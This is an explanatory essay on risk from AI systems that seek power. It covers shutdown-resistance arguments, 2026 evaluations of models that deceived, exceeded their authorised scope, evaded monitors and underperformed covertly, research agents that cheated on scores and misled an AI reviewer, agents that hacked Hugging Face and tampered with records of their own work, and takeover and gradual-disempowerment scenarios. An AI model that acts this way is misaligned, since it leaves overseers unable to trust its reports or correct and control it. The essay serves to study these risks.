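- It covers optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal.
- The shutdown result applies to agents that care about their long-run average reward, so it says less about an agent with a short task.
- "Most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with every shuffle counting equally.

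*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) largely removes the assumption that decisions are optimal. It extends the argument to many ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them from one outcome to another.

The counting assumption is harder to remove. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good ones. A designer could give the highest reward to shutting down on request, although the work on corrigibility shows that this is hard to get right. Turner and colleagues also found a small example in which the action that leads to more power is the better choice for only a third of reward functions. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power would take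 it from others.

### The objection that machines have no survival instinct

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who used to lead AI research at Facebook, has long argued that machines won't necessarily have a drive for self-preservation. Evolution gave people a fear of death, but nobody has to build one into a computer. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in a 2019 article, *Don't fear the Terminator*. Turner and colleagues cite it among works that attribute the worry to treating machines like people.

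The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to stay switched on until it has done so. Bostrom likewise expects a system to protect itself as a means to other goals, even if it places no value on its own survival.

Russell's reply shows that a system could resist shutdown without a survival instinct, but it doesn't show that the coffee robot would. If there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and disabling the switch first would make it too late 5 percent of the time, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. Resistance becomes worthwhile when the task is long, shutdown is likely and the switch is easy to disable. LeCun is right that self-preservation depends on how people design a system, but for the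 same reason, designers can't assume that leaving out the instinct is enough to prevent resistance.

Bostrom points out that a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, but may have a strong reason to protect its goal. A model that readily lets people end a session might therefore still resist retraining that could change its goal.

### The objection that most goals don't favour seizing power

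The coffee example illustrates a more general problem with instrumental convergence. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

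Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He then asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. If Sia has n options, an unbiased choice would give each a probability of 1/n. He finds three biases:

- Sia favours choices that leave less to chance.
- She favours choices that preserve her desires.
- She favours choices that give her more choices later.

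Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. The three biases he does find may be small, since they only make an option more likely than some alternatives. He concludes that they give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

Two of these biases still matter for human oversight, because retraining a system changes its desires and permanently shutting it down leaves it no later choices. Gallow warns that a bias towards more choices isn't the same as a bias towards survival, though the two may overlap in particular decisions. They seem to overlap in a decision about permanent shutdown.

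Other philosophers question even the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

The weakest part of Gallow's analysis is probably the assumption that Sia's desires are random, which he grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. Companies train models to complete long and difficult tasks, and more computing power and wider access often help with these. Real systems might therefore have more reason to acquire resources than Sia does. Companies also train models to stay within their instructions, which has the opposite effect. We can't learn which effect is stronger by studying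 random goals, and Gallow calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

### Models that went beyond their tasks in 2026

AI companies now test whether their models stay within the tasks people give them, and publish some of the results, which have varied between models, in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

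Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help.

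These tests show that a leading model sometimes acts without asking, and that a more capable model can do this more than the one before it. They also show that the tendency can change. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training GPT-6 Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, and its scores improved. The company found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release.

None of this shows that the model had a lasting goal of its own. If training rewards finished tasks, a model may learn to skip questions because they slow it down, like the robot that loses a lot by waiting. It may falsely report success because graders rewarded reports of success. Neither habit requires a goal that outlasts the task or a preference about being switched off. A goal that lasts only as long as the task could still cause trouble if the task takes weeks and the model has access to important systems.

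Good test results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors and deliberately underperform without being detected. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show its ability to do so rather than its inclination. But a model with that ability and a reason to hide something might pass its tests. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

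More specific tests could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give a model the same task under two supervisors who take equally long to reply, one who usually approves requests and one who usually refuses. A model that was only saving time would skip asking about equally often with both, whereas one that was avoiding refusals would skip it more often with the stricter supervisor. Even then, the model might be avoiding refusals only to finish that one task. Evidence of a lasting goal would have to come from elsewhere, for example if the model worked towards the same unrequested outcome in many unrelated tasks, or tried to prevent changes to its behaviour when it learned that people were about to retrain it.

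## Whether intended goals survive from one generation of AI to the next

In a self-improvement loop, each generation of AI helps build the next, so the intended goals have to be passed on correctly every time, not just set correctly once as with a single AI system.

Small losses in how well each AI keeps its intended goals can compound over generations. If each generation keeps 99 percent of what its builder intended, about 60 percent is left after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰). At 95 percent, about 36 percent is left after 20 (0.95²⁰). Goals can't really be measured in percentages, and one serious error could matter more than a hundred trivial ones, but the calculation shows how a fault that would be tolerable in one system can grow when each system builds the next.

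It also assumes that nobody notices or repairs the errors. If each generation instead repaired a tenth of all the error accumulated so far, fidelity would level off at about 92 percent in the first case and 69 percent in the second.

That kind of repair requires a comparison with the original. If a company compares each model only with its immediate predecessor and accepts a change of up to 2 percent, all 50 generations in the first case pass, even though two fifths of the intended goals are lost by the end. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving systems, therefore measures drift from the first model.

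### Traits that pass through training data

Companies commonly train models on the output of other models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait this way even from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
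2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student" on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model, but nobody tells it about cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often says cats. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which uses owls, the student also brings up owls when answering everyday questions.

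Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. Training on the teacher's output moves the student's internal settings towards the teacher's, and if both began with the same settings, the student can also pick up traits that are never mentioned in the data. The researchers found no such transfer between models that had started from different random settings.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained student models with an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT. The student models named wolves in up to 98 percent of their answers when the same instruction was present and in about 13 percent when it was absent, compared with a baseline of 9 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model instead of a small set of added parameters (LoRA).

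Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained a whole, though very small, model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting settings, training data and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of training runs produced a stronger preference than any of the comparison runs, and the typical rise in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the starting settings and the order of the training data both differed, only 19 percent of runs did so, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

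Subliminal learning is therefore a bigger concern when a company keeps retraining one model than when it builds a new one from scratch. None of these experiments passed on a goal that a system would make long-term plans for. A student could also pick up good traits in the same way. The danger is that a predecessor may have a fault nobody knows about, and its output could still influence the student even after every mention of the fault is removed.

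A filter might do better if it looked for statistical patterns. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as in the originals. In one family of models, this preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer.

### When each round trains the next

Those experiments cover one handover, while *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) covers many in succession. In self-distillation, training teaches a model to answer without an extra cue the way it would answer with the cue. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

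The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely. The cue was either the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". Neither cue contains a harmful request, yet over many rounds the models began to comply. On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance stayed about the same or fell.

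These are the worst points of each training run, because the researchers picked the version that scored as most harmful. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, but training on harmless requests that the researchers had selected for their effect did.

These models lost most of their refusals within one training process, which undermines the assumption of a small, steady loss per generation. They did as well as before in mathematics and at following instructions, so a company that tested only their abilities would have missed the loss, though an ordinary safety test would have detected it.

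### Faults that pass through grading

A self-improvement loop also needs a way to decide which changes to keep. People could do this at first, but a fast loop would probably rely on automatic tests or an AI reviewer. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic reviewer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

In the proof, a new version contains a copy of the reviewer and runs it to find out whether the reviewer will accept the new version. The new version then behaves badly if the reviewer will accept it and well if not, so whatever the reviewer decides is wrong. Letting the reviewer make random choices doesn't help, because even then no reviewer can always reach a decision and be wrong at most a third of the time.

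A reviewer can still be safe if it turns down some good changes, and a company might accept that. It can also be perfectly reliable about a limited test, such as whether a program finishes a given task within an hour. But Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which the score on a limited test rises with each update while true performance falls. A one-hour test, for example, can't detect a change that causes harm on the second day.

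Existing self-modifying programs have a milder version of this problem. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. The usual method is to build on the versions with the best test scores, but they found that a version's score poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve. Their result is about ability, not goals, but a reviewer that checks only the next generation could miss a slow change in either.

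A misaligned system could also corrupt its successor deliberately. Chan and colleagues warn that, without enough oversight, such systems could "poison" the development of the next generation. For example, a system that writes training data or grades answers could favour whatever fits its own goals. Unlike drift and faulty grading, deliberate corruption would require a goal that outlasts the system's current task, and there is little evidence so far of such goals.

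### Why a careful builder cannot prove its successor safe

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could predict them in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper in which Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge.

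To approve the successor, the builder therefore has to prove that anything the successor can prove safe really is safe. If both use the same rules of proof, the builder has to prove that its own proofs are always right.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a builder with consistent rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own proofs trustworthy. According to the theorem, if such rules can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", they can also prove X itself. A builder that could prove its own proofs trustworthy could prove that statement for every X, including "1 = 2". It could then prove that 1 = 2, which would make its proofs worthless.

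Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying AI in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors that reason as they do. A builder can approve a successor that uses weaker rules, but that successor can approve only one whose rules are weaker still, so after enough generations the system might be able to prove very little.

Trusting successors without any proof causes a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, an agent must press a button at some point. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's to press it, so it waits. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses the button.

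Partial solutions exist. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves constructed endless sequences of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. The same paper suggests letting a successor think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a system may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two systems of logic that avoid the obstacle. The general problem is still open. Abram Demski is working on when one learning reasoner should trust another, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*.

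None of this stops today's AI from building successors, because doing so doesn't require proofs. Fallenstein and Soares also thought real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. But the obstacle means that better reasoning alone won't give a self-improving system a general guarantee that its goals will survive. The system would have to rely at least partly on tests, as people do.

### Whether AI would refuse to improve itself

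The law professor Peter Salib sees this difficulty as a reason for optimism. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a smarter AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people. If aligning a more capable system is hard, then an AI able to improve itself has good reason not to do so.

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better AI. It could give its successor the objective its makers programmed into it. But if that objective rewards each machine only for the clips it makes itself, the successor will compete with it for steel. The two could instead share an objective that counts all their clips. That would still not guarantee that they had the same goals, because training often produces goals that differ from the programmed objective. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, while its successor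 discovers that casting is faster and learns to value that.

Something similar has happened in experiments. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, although the spare keys were useless.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it learns to see the danger, improve itself and align what it builds. Salib expects these abilities in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. AI of roughly human ability would then want to stop and work on alignment, which would give people time to solve it first. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AI would not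 need to stop, but people would probably be able to solve alignment too.

The argument applies only to systems that have a lasting goal to protect, though they don't need a survival instinct. A system that only completes the tasks people give it has no such goal, so it loses nothing if its successor turns out differently. Salib excludes these tool-like systems from the argument but calls them a serious danger.

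Even a system with a lasting goal might risk building a successor that doesn't share it. Suppose the system could make 10 million paper clips by itself. A successor would make 100 million if it shared the goal, but otherwise would destroy the original and make none. Building the successor would then produce more paper clips on average if the chance that it shares the goal is above 10 percent. The gamble looks even better if people are about to replace the system anyway.

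Some improvements also leave a system's goals largely unchanged. The system could run more copies of itself, move to faster chips, or rewrite the code that runs it so that each answer takes less computing power. Salib replies that copies might compete with one another, that a large group can behave differently from its members, and that new chips require factories, which people would notice. These are reasons for caution, but they apply weakly to more efficient code, which needs no factory and need not change what the system has learned. An intelligence explosion driven by efficiency gains could therefore go quite far before the system had to risk changing its goals.

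Salib's argument is hardest to defend when a system's makers order it to proceed with self-improvement. Writing in May 2024, with GPT-4 as the main example, Salib predicted that AI would plateau at about human level, at least if it had any say. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of AI research because companies had told it to, and Anthropic's pace had probably doubled. This doesn't refute the claim that AI has incentives not to improve itself, since Salib expected people to keep pushing, but it shows that those incentives have not held back progress so far.

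Salib suggests that AI systems might secretly obstruct work on their successors, for example by spoiling data or adding bugs. This is not reassuring, because a system that feared its successor but couldn't refuse to build it would have a motive to secretly pass its own goals on to the successor, which is the deliberate corruption that Chan and colleagues warn about.

### Whether AI can also improve alignment

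If AI can speed up research on making systems more capable, it might also speed up research on giving them the right goals. Anthropic tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

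share recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score)

The best score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60, the best score is 80, and the strong model scores 70 with the weak model's help, then the strong model has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two researchers spend seven days adjusting four existing methods on the task of judging which of two chatbot replies is better. Their best result recovered 23 percent of the performance gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, sharing their findings on a forum, then recovered 97 percent in five days for about $18,000. The team gave each agent a different vague starting point, because without one the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

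The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their methods may partly fit that test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports results in two areas the agents had not worked on, mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

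When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, scores rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was one that had recovered 78 percent. If the technical report is right, the 97 percent method remains untested at that scale. The two models in the original experiment were far smaller, and Wen and colleagues think the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

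The agents also cheated, and Anthropic disqualified the results when it caught them. One agent found that it could work out the correct answer by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents used, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

Transfer was more successful in an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, in small models. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts.

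Chen and colleagues also tried a real handover, in which a model helps align a slightly stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap between that version's safety score and a perfect one. Anthropic's full training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same type of automated audit used to measure these gains, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

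This is direct evidence that a self-improvement loop could repair some faults as well as pass them on. But the repair works only for faults that people already know how to measure. The agents still cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and in eight cases by trying to mislead the AI reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

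Slow feedback is another difficulty. In the main experiments, the agents could try a method in about half an hour, so they could make hundreds of attempts. More dangerous faults may appear only after a system has worked on something for days, and each attempt to fix them would take longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might therefore keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

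## From lost control to existential catastrophe

People often lose control of things they have built and then regain it. They put out the fire, recall the product or pass a new law. If AI is an existential risk, there must be some reason why people could not recover in the same way.

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that losing control of a misaligned system could lead to existential catastrophe because a system with its own plans could work against the people trying to stop it, for example by hiding copies of itself. Radioactive contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

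A disaster can do great damage without being permanent. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the country recovered. Showing that AI could do great harm is therefore not enough to show that the loss would be permanent. Some writers describe a sudden loss, in which AI becomes too powerful to oppose, while others describe a slow one, in which people lose their influence without being attacked.

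### A decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a strategic advantage decisive if it would let its holder take complete control of the world. The holder could be an AI system, or a company or government that controls one.

A lead of a few months rarely matters much, because rivals soon catch up. But if research went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. This is why accounts of Bostrom's scenario usually include an intelligence explosion.

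The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom thinks human leaders are held back by scruples, fear of failure and the need to keep their own side together, and that an AI system might have none of these restraints. The example also suggests that being years ahead in one technology is not enough to gain global control.

A system would need resources as well as intelligence to take over the world. Carlsmith lists some it might need, including more computers, money, laboratories, weapons, and people or robots to do physical work. Acquiring them takes time and can attract attention. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and some research requires slow experiments. A system that outperforms every individual expert could still lose to a large organisation with its own AI tools.

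Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Progress there requires little physical construction. Rivals who expected this might attack first, which could prevent a takeover but start a war. The lead might also disappear if the technology spread quickly.

People could lose control of their future even if no single AI system takes over. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have no say over their future, although no one person or institution rules the world. Many competing AI systems could leave people in the same position.

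### The case that everyone would die

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Companies train their models instead of designing them in detail, so nobody chooses exactly which goals a model ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any of the resulting goals would be best achieved by keeping people alive. The system could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the land, energy and materials they need, and it might expect them to interfere.

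In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, obtains money, gets people to work for it and has a deadly virus made. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that events would unfold this way. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far better player, where you can predict who will win but not the moves.

But chess players start with equal pieces, and a much better player can still lose if they start without a queen and both rooks. An AI might start with no factories, no army and a power supply that people control. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also objects that the book treats as certain what others treat as a probability. The book's conclusion does require a lot of confidence that the AI would end up with the wrong goals and that no defence would work.

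To kill everyone and keep running, an AI system would need a weapon that could reach even isolated communities. It would also need machines to run power stations, repair data centres and make new chips. People do most of that work today, so a system that killed everyone now would soon lose its electricity. A system that planned ahead would have to wait for robots to take over those jobs, and might behave well in the meantime.

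This dependence on people gives them some protection for now, but not against a reckless system or one that took control and kept some people alive to work for it.

### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Weaker systems might try to gain power, fail and get caught. Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots" and would prefer them to come early, while people can still contain the systems and learn from what happened.

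The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was arguably a warning shot. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. The incident shows that many agents can work together to get around their restrictions. It doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake, because what they took might have helped them pass the tests.

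Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive and other industry leaders then called for slower development, but the Trump administration rejected the idea.

Carlsmith argued in 2021 that warning shots might not be enough. Developers may correct the behaviour they saw but not its cause. If they penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to tell only lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict when they would be caught. And some developers may continue despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which governments still haven't solved even though scientists agreed about it in the 1980s.

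Societies have heeded some warnings, though. Nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in some countries, and societies have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. An intelligence explosion would make this kind of correction harder because it would leave less time between the first serious warning and a system that nobody could stop.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human work to function, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. If AI did the work instead, that need would disappear, and people's votes and purchases would have less influence.

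In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If companies replaced most workers with AI, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments could change in a similar way. Some states that live on oil revenue depend little on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which limits what any government can do to its people, but automated forces might remove that limit.

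Solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages, but they become dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over what happens. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. An electricity shortage would make that competition fiercer, so an energy limit that prevented an intelligence explosion could make absolute disempowerment worse.

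Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50 percent.

For this scenario to happen, AI and robots would have to do nearly all useful work more cheaply than people, including running the state. It wouldn't require a secret plan or a new weapon. Governments could interrupt the process by requiring human oversight, restricting what AI systems may own or taxing AI revenue. But each measure would sacrifice some economic value, so countries that adopted it might fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

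One objection is that people would still own the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners as a counterexample, since they lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A slow process does leave more chances to interrupt it, and people may well notice what is happening. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. It is less clear that people would act while governments and companies still needed them.

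### If AI levels off near human ability

Carlsmith does not assume an intelligence explosion. If most of the leading AI systems were misaligned and also produced most scientific progress and economic growth, people would be in a weak position even if this had come about slowly.

To see what could still go wrong, suppose that AI levels off at the ability of the best human experts, perhaps working a few times faster, and that its electricity use stays at the 2025 level. AI-focused data centres then used about 170 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 19 gigawatts. The number of AI experts they could run depends on how much power each one needs:

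| Power per AI expert | Compared with a brain | Experts running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kilowatts | 1,000 times as much | 1 million |
| 2 kilowatts | 100 times | 10 million |
| 200 watts | 10 times | 100 million |
| 20 watts | the same | 1 billion |

The rough estimate of 20 million researchers for OpenAI's computers alone points to one of the middle rows.

A decisive strategic advantage is much less likely in this world, because rivals could catch up and teams of human experts with their own AI could understand any plan a system devised. But a government that had millions of extra experts before its rivals did might still gain a dangerous lead.

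Sudden extinction also becomes less likely, but remains possible. Designing a dangerous virus might take only expert ability, and a large group of AI agents could include many with expertise in biology. The agents would still need a laboratory to make the virus, and a way to keep their computers running after people were gone.

Gradual disempowerment requires a lot of AI, but the AI doesn't have to be smarter than people. A million experts working day and night would work as many hours as about 4 million people working 40-hour weeks. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so nearly all of them would still be needed in the top row. In the bottom row, AI could match the working hours of the whole human workforce, although physical jobs would also need robots and power to run them.

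The energy objection is therefore strongest against the slow scenario, which needs the most AI. But the limit would have to last for decades, while people kept building power stations and chips became more efficient. A smaller change could also do permanent harm. A ruler who wanted to stay in power might need AI to replace only the soldiers, officials and other people whose cooperation matters most. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could let someone seize power with less human support.

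### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to put a number on the risk from AI systems that seek power. He considered systems that outperform the best people at important tasks such as science or strategy, can make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
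| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result was about 5 percent in April 2021, and a year later he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

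If someone now considers the first two premises settled and keeps the other estimates unchanged, the result rises to about 10 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether safe systems are hard to build and whether people could contain unsafe ones.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of a long chain of premises can make a risk look too small. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20 percent chance. Each premise then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5 percent. But the chance that all three are true is 26 percent, because the premises tend to be true or false together.

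Carlsmith uses conditional probabilities to try to avoid this mistake, but it is hard to imagine how your other beliefs would change if an earlier premise turned out to be true. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any premise gets at most 53 percent from six premises and 28 percent from twelve, even if the longer version only splits each step in two. Catastrophe could also happen in ways that the premises don't cover, so Carlsmith treats his figure as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by AI seeking power.

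A chain of premises can also make a risk look too large. If one premise has a 1 percent chance of being true, but someone who dislikes extreme numbers gives it 20 percent, the final estimate is 20 times too high. Carlsmith worries that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and that he mostly discusses the subject with people who are already concerned about it. Using fewer premises doesn't remove these problems, because one broad premise can hide several things that all have to be true. Carlsmith's three-premise version again gave about 5 percent, but by then he was used to thinking with the original six.

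### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would advance faster than society could understand or control it.

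That does not mean the researchers expected extinction, since some were mainly worried about one company or country gaining too much power, or about losing their jobs. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said that, working inside the companies, they had seen earlier objections fail. Some academics said that raising the subject could harm a researcher's reputation, and sceptics pointed out that companies need to impress investors.

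Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

The newest large survey with estimates of extinction risk dates from 2023, although AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round whose results were still to come. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the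 question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so the median is not a consensus. The result also depends on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent before the discussion began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10 percent to the survey's question. Their agreement adds little evidence, since they learned from much of the same writing.

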